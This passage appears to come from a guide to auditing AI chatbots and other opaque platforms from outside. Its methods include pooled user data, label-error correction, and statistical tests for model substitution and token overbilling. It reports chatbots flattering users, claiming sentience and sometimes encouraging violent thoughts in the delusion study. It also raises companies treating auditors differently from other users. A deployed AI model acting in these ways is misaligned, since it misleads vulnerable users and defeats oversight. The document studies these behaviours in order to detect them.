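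### When only some requests go elsewhere

A company can also change the model for only a share of requests, as ChatGPT's router does. An auditor's queries then mostly reach the original model, so the two sets of answers being compared differ less. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that if a share ε of requests goes to a substitute, the number of queries needed to detect it scales between 1/ε and 1/ε². The lower figure applies when the substitute gives answers that the original almost never would. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% therefore means the auditor needs 10 to 100 times as many queries.

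*API-TAIL* (2026) is a test for such mixtures. Its experiments used 200 queries per audit, and some services sent 10% of requests to a substitute. On services without a substitute, the highest false-alarm rate in each of four groups of tests ranged from 0.2% to 6.9%. At 6.9%, an auditor who ran the test every day could get several false alarms in a few months, so a single alarm is a reason to repeat the test.

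These calculations assume that the company picks requests at random. If it switches models only for certain topics, as Fable 5 does for most questions about biology, then 10,000 fixed prompts about history will never reveal the switch. Pooled complaints can suggest which topics the prompts should cover.

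## Measuring a chatbot's behavior from its users' conversations

An auditor needs real conversations, and a way to read thousands of them, to learn how often a chatbot flatters users, refuses their requests or encourages a delusion. Sending an API the same prompts every day can reveal that a model has changed, but it reveals little about how a chatbot treats its users. They have long conversations, come back weeks later, and mention their health, jobs and marriages, all of which can affect the answers.

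### What fixed test prompts miss

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much personal context affects sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. American college students used the researchers' chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks. The 38 students in the analysis sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a student's context. A language model judged whether each answer found any fault with the person asking.

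When the models also received a memory profile of the student, sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic with the students' chats but not with their profiles. It also became 15% more sycophantic with invented conversations, so a long conversation may have some effect whatever it contains. A test without context would have understated the sycophancy of most of these models by different amounts, so it could have ranked them wrongly.

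Even the user can't see some of the context a chatbot uses. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier chats that suggested a risk of suicide or violence. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them in later chats if they are relevant to a serious concern. A question about medication might then get a more cautious answer than the same question from a new account. Test prompts from new accounts can't reveal this difference, but a donated chat history at least contains the earlier chats.

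A company can also reconfigure a model without renaming it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning at two settings on January 10, 2026, because users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the reasoning at a third setting, which it restored on February 4.

### Why a rate depends on the users too

Users choose what to ask, so a refusal rate depends on both the system and its users. In the earlier example, a chatbot's refusal rate more than doubled only because medical questions made up more of its traffic.

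Many studies still rely on WildChat, the older collection, in which conversations tend to be short. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to record their chats, and *WildChat* (2024) describes the first million conversations. People reached the service through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so WildChat represents people who went looking for a free chatbot there and didn't mind being recorded. *RAW* describes them as skewed toward enthusiasts and testers.

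WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled IP address, so one person can look like several, and several people sharing an office can look like one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period and treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution.

Two refusal rates from WildChat show how much the measured rate can depend on the choice of conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found an explicit refusal in 138 of 450 labeled conversations, or 30.7%. Many of these users wanted something the chatbot couldn't do, such as produce output other than text, and 62.9% of the conversations in that category contained a refusal. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model, refused only 2.3% of the 100,000 WildChat prompts its developers sent it. The models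 differ, but most of the gap probably comes from which conversations each study used.

When several models receive the same prompts, differences in their refusal rates come from the models rather than the users. GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3% of Beam's prompts, and Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 2.7%. However, Beam uses only single messages in English, so the comparison has most of the weaknesses of any other fixed test.

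In the largest datasets that *RAW* studied, the refusal rate tripled during the collection period, even though at least 99.7% of the conversations in each WildChat dataset used a single version of the model. Users had probably begun asking for different things, but a new filter outside the model could also have caused the increase.

A few persistent users can raise the measured refusal rate considerably if an auditor counts refusals per message. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the nonempty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Counting per conversation or per user avoids much of this inflation.

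### Turning conversations into a rate

The auditor first has to define the behavior precisely enough that two people would apply the definition the same way. Beam's developers counted refusals separately from "pivots", in which the model turns to something other than what the user asked for. If pivots counted as refusals, Beam's refusal rate would be 3.4% instead of 2.3%. Some behaviors depend on what the user wanted, so Ojewale and colleagues built MonitrLLM to record the user's purpose alongside the transcript.

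People can label a few hundred chats, but for larger pools auditors usually use a language model. *RAW*'s automated labels cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. A second model agreed with them 89% of the time, but two models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't establish accuracy. The auditor should have people label a sample without seeing the model's answers and then calculate two numbers:

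- sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags;
- specificity, the share of all other chats that it clears.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these numbers to correct the rate, with a formula that dates from 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a labeler flags 6% of chats as sycophantic, catches 80% of the true cases and clears 97% of the rest. The true rate is

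(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 3.9%.

In 10,000 chats, about 390 would be true cases. The labeler would catch 312 of them and wrongly flag 288 of the other 9,610, for a total of 600 flags. Almost half of the flagged chats would be false alarms, even though the labeler labels about 96% of all chats correctly.

The answer is very sensitive to the share of ordinary chats that the labeler wrongly flags:

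| Ordinary chats wrongly flagged | True rate if the labeler flags 6% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 6% | 0% |

If that share is about 3%, people would have to label about 1,100 ordinary chats to measure it to within one percentage point. Even then, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 5.1%. Errors in sensitivity matter less here. If the labeler caught 70% of true cases instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 4.5%.

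The correction becomes unstable when the model labels chats poorly, because its denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers an alternative that starts from the rate in the hand-labeled sample and adjusts it for the difference between the model's flag rates in the whole pool and in the sample.

No formula can correct for a labeler that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and in one dataset it reported none. The paper points out that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

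An auditor who hand-labels flagged and unflagged chats at different rates also has to weight the results. Suppose the labeler flags 600 of 10,000 chats, and the auditor checks 300 flagged and 300 unflagged ones. Each flagged chat in the sample then represents two in the pool, and each unflagged one represents about 31. The auditor would find about 156 true cases among the flagged chats and two or three among the others. Without weighting, the auditor might conclude that the labeler catches 98% of true cases, when it really catches 80%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample by the same random procedure as the main one and reweighting it in the same way.

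### Delusions in 19 people's chats

News reports in 2025 described people who had become convinced, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made great discoveries or that the chatbot was conscious. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the chats of 19 such people. The chats came through a survey for people who believed a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

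Gemini 3 Flash labeled the messages for 28 behaviors. By its labels, the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Moore and colleagues put the share of sycophantic messages at more than 70% in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures are hard to compare with the results from the 38 students, because the paper's definition of sycophancy was much broader. It included summarizing what the user had just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which is often harmless.

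The researchers labeled 560 messages themselves, and their labels matched Gemini's 77.9% of the time. For each behavior, this sample contained ten messages that Gemini had flagged and ten random ones, too few to correct the estimated rate of that behavior for Gemini's labeling errors.

Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged as showing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal ones but only 82 of 133 violent ones, so the flagged count of violent messages was 62% higher than the confirmed count. They didn't read all the messages that Gemini hadn't flagged, so the number it missed is unknown. If it caught 80% of the violent messages, the true total was about 103.

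After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged them in 16.7% of cases and encouraged them in 33.3%. The text elsewhere gives 17% for encouragement, possibly a mix-up of the two figures. Even 17% encouragement would be alarming, but both encouragement figures are based on 82 messages from at most 19 people.

None of these percentages applies to ordinary users, because Moore and colleagues selected people who reported harm and excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By that estimate, a random sample would need about 27,000 weekly users to include 19 such users. Recruiting through a support group was the only practical way for outsiders to see such conversations.

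We can learn more about how the chatbots responded by comparing messages within the logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long as usual after messages with romantic interest. But people who are already attached may both flirt more and stay longer, so this doesn't show that the chatbot's affection kept them talking.

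An auditor could test this by replaying a conversation twice, ending it either just before or just after the romantic message, and comparing the replies. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so nobody can now repeat these conversations in the app where most of them took place.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Donated histories can also expose part of the hidden context. When ChatGPT saves a fact about a user for later conversations, it calls an internal tool named "bio", and the exported history records the call. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these records to study which facts ChatGPT saves and who decides to save them.

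They analyzed the histories of 80 people from the collection that Karnam and colleagues used. The donors came from Prolific, had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and obtained their data under the GDPR. Most lived in the United States or Europe. The histories of 65 donors contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

Users had asked for only 84 of these entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. Dash and colleagues found the requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This search might have missed a request like "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and might have wrongly counted a phrase like "I can't remember". Even if it missed half of the requests, 92% of the entries would still have been created without one. OpenAI's help page told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so the finding is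 consistent with that page and adds the share of entries saved this way.

OpenAI also said that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. GPT-4o, which labeled the entries, found data in the GDPR's specially protected categories in 7% of them. One entry did record, in Italian, that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. But the 7% is uncertain. Two researchers checked 100 entries, of which only about seven would be sensitive. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 74% of the time across ordinary and specially protected personal data combined. If GPT-4o caught 80% of the sensitive entries and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the true share would be 2.7%.

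The labels for psychological information were more reliable, with 93% agreement. About 52% of the entries contained such information, most often a desire or goal. GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as directly stating or paraphrasing what the user had written, and 9% as having weak support or none. One weakly supported entry recorded that a user liked Nirvana, when the user had only asked for similar bands.

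Dash and colleagues then gave open-weight models examples from five donors and had the models predict the memory ChatGPT would write after a given message. Two researchers rated about 80% of the predictions they examined as very similar to the real entries. This is an unusually direct attempt to reproduce part of a deployed system's policy, but it mainly concerned what ChatGPT writes when it saves a memory, rather than when it saves one.

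The results describe a system that has since changed. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* that OpenAI introduced a system in June 2026 that continually updates a profile of each user. Users can read a summary of the profile, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT uses.

### How users discovered ChatGPT's model switching

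On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model no matter which model the user had selected.

On September 27, users reported that ChatGPT was switching models on them. The next day one of them ran tests and published the results as *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025). The paper reports that messages meant for GPT-5's automatic mode went to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a variant OpenAI had not documented. The Decoder reported that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch in these tests, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Users also found what seemed to be a second route, to "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for requests that might be illegal.

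Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many complaints came from subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o and couldn't turn the switching off. In the statement Willison reproduced, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that the company was testing the switching. He said it applied to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress, and that the switch might be to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.

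OpenAI changed the rule again on October 3. It updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and said that the model now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT would therefore send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected automatic mode or a model without reasoning.

Users established that the switching occurred and that it reached well beyond people in acute distress. They also established that it began after September 2, when OpenAI described it as a plan, and by September 27. Turley confirmed their main finding within a day or so of their reports.

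The users' conversations were not enough to establish exactly what triggered the switch to another model. The system might have been responding to emotional words, attachment to the chatbot, or even slight signs of distress. Earlier messages might also have affected the result. OpenAI was running a test that may not have included every account, so a message that stayed with the original model on one account was weak evidence about the rule.

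A pool of users could have narrowed down what triggered the switch by sending the same message from many new accounts and changing one phrase at a time. If "my dog died, so help me write an email to my boss" switched models and "my car died, so help me write an email to my boss" didn't, that would suggest grief was the trigger. However, the users had less than a week before OpenAI changed which model received these messages. If the trigger was itself a trained model, even a long study would have produced a record of which messages set it off rather than a rule that anyone could write down.

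### What companies can count

A company can sample from all of its users' conversations, including those of people who would never donate them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person, so correlation between sessions from the same person reduces the effective sample size only slightly. If that correlation were 0.2 and the sessions were spread evenly across users, they would provide as much information as about 350,000 independent sessions. The best-known outside analysis of Claude Code's decline that spring used the logs of a single programmer.

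Anthropic can also check labels against records that outsiders don't have. A model classified each session from its transcript. Of the sessions it classified as ones where Claude created or modified code, more than 90% had code changes in the automatic logs.

A large sample doesn't remove labeling errors. Anthropic reports that sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Anthropic used models to label both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made the user look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions with work of similar kind and value, but this doesn't solve the problem.

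Success rates rose over the seven months, which include the weeks when users complained most about Claude Code. A rise over that long a period could easily hide a dip of a few weeks.

Company-scale samples are most valuable for measuring rare behavior. *Who's in Charge?* used 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 and found that Claude appeared to have actually distorted a user's view of reality in 0.048% of conversations. The 95% interval, from 0.045% to 0.052%, is far narrower than any outside pool provides.

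The interval is about as wide as sampling error alone would make it, so it doesn't account for the labeler's mistakes. If the labeler wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, it would flag about 0.05% of conversations even if Claude had never distorted anyone's view of reality. To show that the false-alarm rate is lower than that, people would have to check about 6,000 ordinary conversations and find no false flags. Reading the roughly 720 flagged conversations would take less work, but privacy rules may prevent a company's staff from doing so.

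OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in its estimates of mental health emergencies. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad answer. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses in these conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Outsiders can't rerun either company's analysis because the conversations are private. But they can apply a company's published definitions to donated chats and ask questions the company left out.

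## Checking the inference against the company's own account

Companies sometimes explain a decision to the person affected, release data or publish part of their code. An auditor can use this material to check an inferred rule, much as researchers did with ads whose targeting they had chosen themselves. But the company's account may be incomplete or wrong, so the auditor also has to check it against the pooled observations. Anthropic's report on Claude Code, for instance, confirmed the users' main complaint but didn't explain most of the decline in the best-known logs.

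### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that misstates the reason for an automated decision to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but blames their white shoes. The paper treats an explanation as a general claim that whenever the stated reason applies, the stated decision follows. Someone turned away can confirm that their own shoes are white, but can't tell whether the bouncer refuses everyone else in white shoes.

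A single explanation therefore can't rule out a hidden reason. To prove this, Le Merrer and Trédan consider every possible yes-or-no rule that uses only permitted attributes, such as clothing. Each rule has an opposite that reverses its decision for every person. One rule in each pair would have refused this person, so exactly half of the permitted rules fit what the person saw, and a dishonest company can always cite one of them.

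Several people can learn more by comparing what happened to them. Suppose a lender says that it considers only income and time at the current address, and three applicants share their results:

| | Time at address | Income | Age | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 months | €30,000 | 23 | Refused | Less than a year at this address |
| Ben | 6 months | €60,000 | 24 | Approved | Sufficient income |
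| Carla | 6 months | €30,000 | 51 | Approved | Sufficient income |

The lender's explanation that it refused Ana because she had moved recently looks fine until it is compared with other decisions. Ben moved just as recently and got the loan, so a recent move can't always lead to a refusal. The lender could reply that Ben's high income made up for it, in which case the explanation it gave Ana was incomplete. But income can't explain why the lender approved Carla, who earns the same as Ana and has lived at her address for just as long. No fixed rule based only on income and time at an address could refuse Ana and approve Carla.

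Le Merrer and Trédan call two people like Ana and Carla an incoherent pair. The pair shows that the lender's account is wrong, but it doesn't show that age was the real reason, since Ana and Carla probably differ in many other ways. The lender might also have changed its rule between the two applications.

Incoherent pairs are hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to classify people in a standard dataset of 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks. They replaced some of each person's attributes with another customer's and checked whether the decision changed. Replacing employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status together changed 4.25% of decisions. Replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculated that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent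 one. Those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% would require only about 107 and 1,704 pairs.

The researchers could create a perfect match by editing a profile, but real donors seldom match so closely. A pool of 1,000 donors contains 499,500 pairs. If there were 20 permitted yes-or-no traits, each held by half the donors and unrelated to the others, fewer than one pair on average would match on every trait. Real traits are correlated, which produces more matches, but an auditor will still usually find many contradictions like the one between Ana and Ben and few like the one between Ana and Carla. Le Merrer and Trédan recommend pooling users' observations anyway, because an isolated user has almost no chance of catching a false explanation.

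### Facebook's ad explanations

Facebook lets users click a button to see why they were shown an ad. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations by buying ads, so they knew the real targeting. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, they named at most one of the attributes the advertiser had chosen, usually the most common one. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both football and payday loans, the explanation would probably mention only football. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding a more common one.

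Some explanations also suggested criteria that didn't exist. Quartz reported that they could mention a location when the researchers hadn't specified one. Facebook replied that its review of ads before they ran aimed to catch malicious advertisers' attempts at concealment. That might stop some bad ads, but it wouldn't make the explanations for the remaining ads complete.

Comparing people as Ana and Ben did works badly for ads. Many football fans won't see a given ad because the budget ran out or another advertiser bid more, so their experience doesn't contradict the explanation. An auditor can instead look for what the recipients have in common. Suppose the explanation names only football, and a tenth of the panel's football fans are also interested in payday loans, but all five who received the ad are. If that interest didn't affect who received the ad, all five would share it only about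 once in 100,000 times. Even after the auditor corrects for having searched through 321 other interests, the explanation very probably left something out. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the advertiser chose the missing criterion or Facebook's software found it.

Facebook began showing users more of the interests used to target an ad in 2019, and since 2023 the Digital Services Act has required large platforms to tell users the main parameters that determine who sees an ad. But platforms' own software now does much of the targeting, so a complete list of the advertiser's choices would often explain less about why a user saw an ad than it would have in 2018.

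### A dataset that left out half the users

Facebook also gave academics a dataset on the links people saw, clicked and shared. In September 2021, after researchers had been using it for two years, Facebook told them that the US data was wrong. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the US data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, the ones whose activity revealed their political leanings.

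Engadget reported that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. The two didn't match, so at least one had to be wrong. Giglietto didn't need users' records to discover this, but he couldn't tell from the mismatch alone which one was wrong. Outside researchers couldn't verify the public report because they had no access to the data behind it.

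The error affected results less than one might expect. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with corrected data. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%. The flawed data had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests an honest mistake.

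A limitation that researchers already knew about distorted the estimate more than the hidden error did. The dataset excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares, and fake news was more likely than other content to pass that threshold. In a representative sample without the cutoff, only 2.5% of clicks went to fake news. The hidden error had added three percentage points to the estimate, and the known cutoff had added another four and a half.

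Researchers in Europe now have legal routes to platform data, and Meta has replaced CrowdTangle, its older tool for tracking public posts, with a new library. The sock puppet test of Instagram's official channel showed that researchers still need independent records to check the data they receive.

### OpenSCHUFA and the published credit score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people, and its scores can affect whether someone gets a loan or a phone contract. In 2018 the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch asked people to donate their SCHUFA reports. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, more than 3,000 people did, and data journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analyzed about 2,000 of the reports.

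Some donors had rather poor scores even though SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. In one case, two versions of a score differed by up to 10%, and some companies still used the older version. Columbia Journalism Review reported that scores also tended to be better for older people, women and people who moved less often. The journalists stressed that the sample was not representative. The Open Knowledge Foundation acknowledged that the sample was too small to support firm conclusions about the formula and that donors came mainly from certain social circles. SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions in detail but forbade them to quote or even summarize the answers.

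SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026 and published the rules for calculating it. The score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria, down from about 250, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. Because the published rules describe a new model, they can't directly confirm what OpenSCHUFA inferred about the old one. The closest comparison is with SCHUFA's description of its older scores, which lists the types of data they may use but gives no weights.

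| What the donated reports suggested | SCHUFA on its older scores | SCHUFA on the new score |
|---|---|---|
| Older people score better | Date of birth may count | Age is not a criterion |
| People who move often score worse | The number and dates of addresses may count | Up to 94 points for time at the current address |
| Women score better | Gender is not among the examples given | Gender is not a criterion |
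| A person can score poorly without a missed payment | Credit history and recent credit activity may count | A clean payment record earns 264 of the 999 points |

The disclosures support the findings about age and addresses fairly well, at least in showing that SCHUFA could have used both. The advantage for women is harder to interpret. SCHUFA's older scores may have used gender directly, or the women who donated reports may have differed from the men in some other way.

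AlgorithmWatch's summary of the findings doesn't estimate any factor's weight. SCHUFA revealed one of the largest weights only when reducing it. The company says that inquiries, such as those that follow a loan application, made up 40% of its previous score for banks and make up about 20% of the new one. Outsiders had correctly identified several features of the old scores but were far from being able to calculate a score.

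The new rules also show how an advantage for older people can remain even when age is not a criterion. SCHUFA says that age, gender, origin and name are not criteria, according to the German personal finance publication Biallo (2026). On SCHUFA's published scale, a 22-year-old who moved six months ago and whose oldest bank contract is four years old gets no points for the address and 23 for the contract. A 50-year-old who has had the same address and bank contract for 20 years gets 94 + 69 = 163 points. The 140-point gap is nearly a sixth of the whole scale, and no 22-year-old could realistically close it. Donated reports would reveal this gap, but an auditor who had only the reports might wrongly conclude that SCHUFA used age.

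Users' records can also test the new disclosure. The points for the 12 criteria add up, so donors could check whether their totals match the published scales and whether SCHUFA has the right dates. One person told a German consumer center that SCHUFA would correct the age of an address only if the person paid for an official certificate, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026).

vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations, reviewed complaints from March to May 2026. Many people had seen their scores fall when the new system arrived, although their finances hadn't changed. One man with no debts and more than €300,000 in readily available money got 695 points. This doesn't contradict the published rules, since SCHUFA has no data on people's savings. vzbv selected especially striking cases and warns that they can't show how common such problems are.

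The published rules also don't yet cover every decision. In 2026 SCHUFA said about 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using the new one, and it expected about 50% to do so by the end of the year. People can therefore calculate a score that their bank doesn't use. An auditor who finds that a refusal doesn't fit the published score should first ask which score the bank used.

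### X's feed and its released code

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, and X, as the company is now called, released the code for a rebuilt system in January 2026. In both versions, a model predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways, and the system combines the predictions:

score = Σ weight of each response × predicted probability of that response

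In April 2023 Twitter listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of each. Counting only these two responses, A scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 and B scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28, so B ranks higher. If the weight of a reply were 2, A would score 0.07 and B 0.05, so A would rank higher. The same code can therefore produce different feeds depending on the weights.

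In their 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts. The published code contained no instruction to do this. It did label authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk, but Twitter said it used the labels only to measure the system's effects, and soon removed them. A system that rewards predicted replies would still promote conservative posts if its model predicted more replies to them. That tendency would be in the trained model, which Twitter didn't release. The code is therefore compatible with the experiment but doesn't establish why conservative posts did well.

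The code released in 2026 fits another audit better. X says the new system has dropped hand-designed features and relies on a model that learns from each user's past activity. In Morosini and colleagues' test, the age, gender and location displayed on accounts made almost no difference on average, as one would expect from a system that relies mainly on behavior. However, the audit may have studied an earlier version.

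X left the weights out of its January 2026 release, citing security. An outsider also needs the trained model, the data it learned from, and live settings such as which experiments are running and on whom. Even a complete release wouldn't prove that X's servers run the published code, but an auditor can still test parts of it. Both versions, for example, include a step that limits how many posts by the same author appear close together. If an author's posts were no more spread out in donated feeds than in random shuffles of the same posts, something would be wrong with the published account.

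### Checking the token count on a bill

AI companies that sell API access usually charge by the token, and the customer has to trust the company's count. The customer can't tell the count from the text alone, because a model can produce the same words from different tokens. "Morocco" might be one token or three. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens, but a dishonest provider splits up the last word and charges for more.

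Their test estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly the same text. The evidence from one answer is

E = tokens billed − estimated average

An honest provider will sometimes be above the average and sometimes below it, so E should average zero. The auditor combines the evidence with the same kind of betting game that Chugg and colleagues use to test fairness:

new M = old M × (1 + λE)

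M starts at 1, and the auditor accuses the provider if M passes 20. The stake λ has to be small enough that M can't become negative. For one Llama model, Velasco and colleagues set λ at 0.07. If every answer had an excess of exactly one token, M would pass 20 after 45 answers, because 1.07⁴⁵ ≈ 21. With an excess of three tokens per answer, 16 answers would be enough. Real answers vary more than this, but in the experiments the test caught dishonest providers in fewer than about 70 answers.

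The chance of ever accusing an honest provider is at most 5%. Velasco and colleagues audited three simulated honest providers 150 times each, using up to 100 answers per audit, and had no false alarms. By the rule of three, this puts the false-alarm rate for each provider below about 2% for audits of that length.

The test needs the prompts, the full answers, the billed token counts and the model's probabilities for each next token. Anyone can get the probabilities for a model with public weights by running a copy, but for Claude or ChatGPT the company or a regulator would have to give the auditor access. Velasco and colleagues point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances, but an ordinary chatbot usually isn't classed as high-risk. The test can't check charges for hidden reasoning, because it needs the text of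 that reasoning. So far, the researchers have tried it only on simulated providers with fairly small models.

The auditor can use old bills, so a provider that stopped overcharging when it heard about the audit could still be caught if users had saved their prompts, answers and token counts. But the users would have to save all their bills or a random selection. An honest provider's model occasionally uses more tokens than usual for a given text, so the test could wrongly flag that provider if users kept only the bills that looked too high.

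### When auditors get different treatment

A company may treat auditors differently from other users, either to look better or because unusual accounts set off its security systems. In the best-known precedent, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2014 and found far more pollution than in official tests. Volkswagen admitted the following year that software in its cars had behaved differently during tests.

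Ordinary users' records serve the same purpose as those road measurements. The company has to give its customers the real product, and records from before an audit show what customers received when the company knew of nobody checking. These records are especially valuable to an auditor without inside access, since the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained could not recognize manipulated answers from individual predictions alone.

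To use the records, the auditor compares the answers that auditors' accounts and ordinary accounts received to the same requests at about the same time. With about 200 accounts of each type and one answer per account, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 20%. Auditors' accounts are often new and have little history, though, which could produce a difference even if the company doesn't treat auditors specially, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary people who have just signed up.
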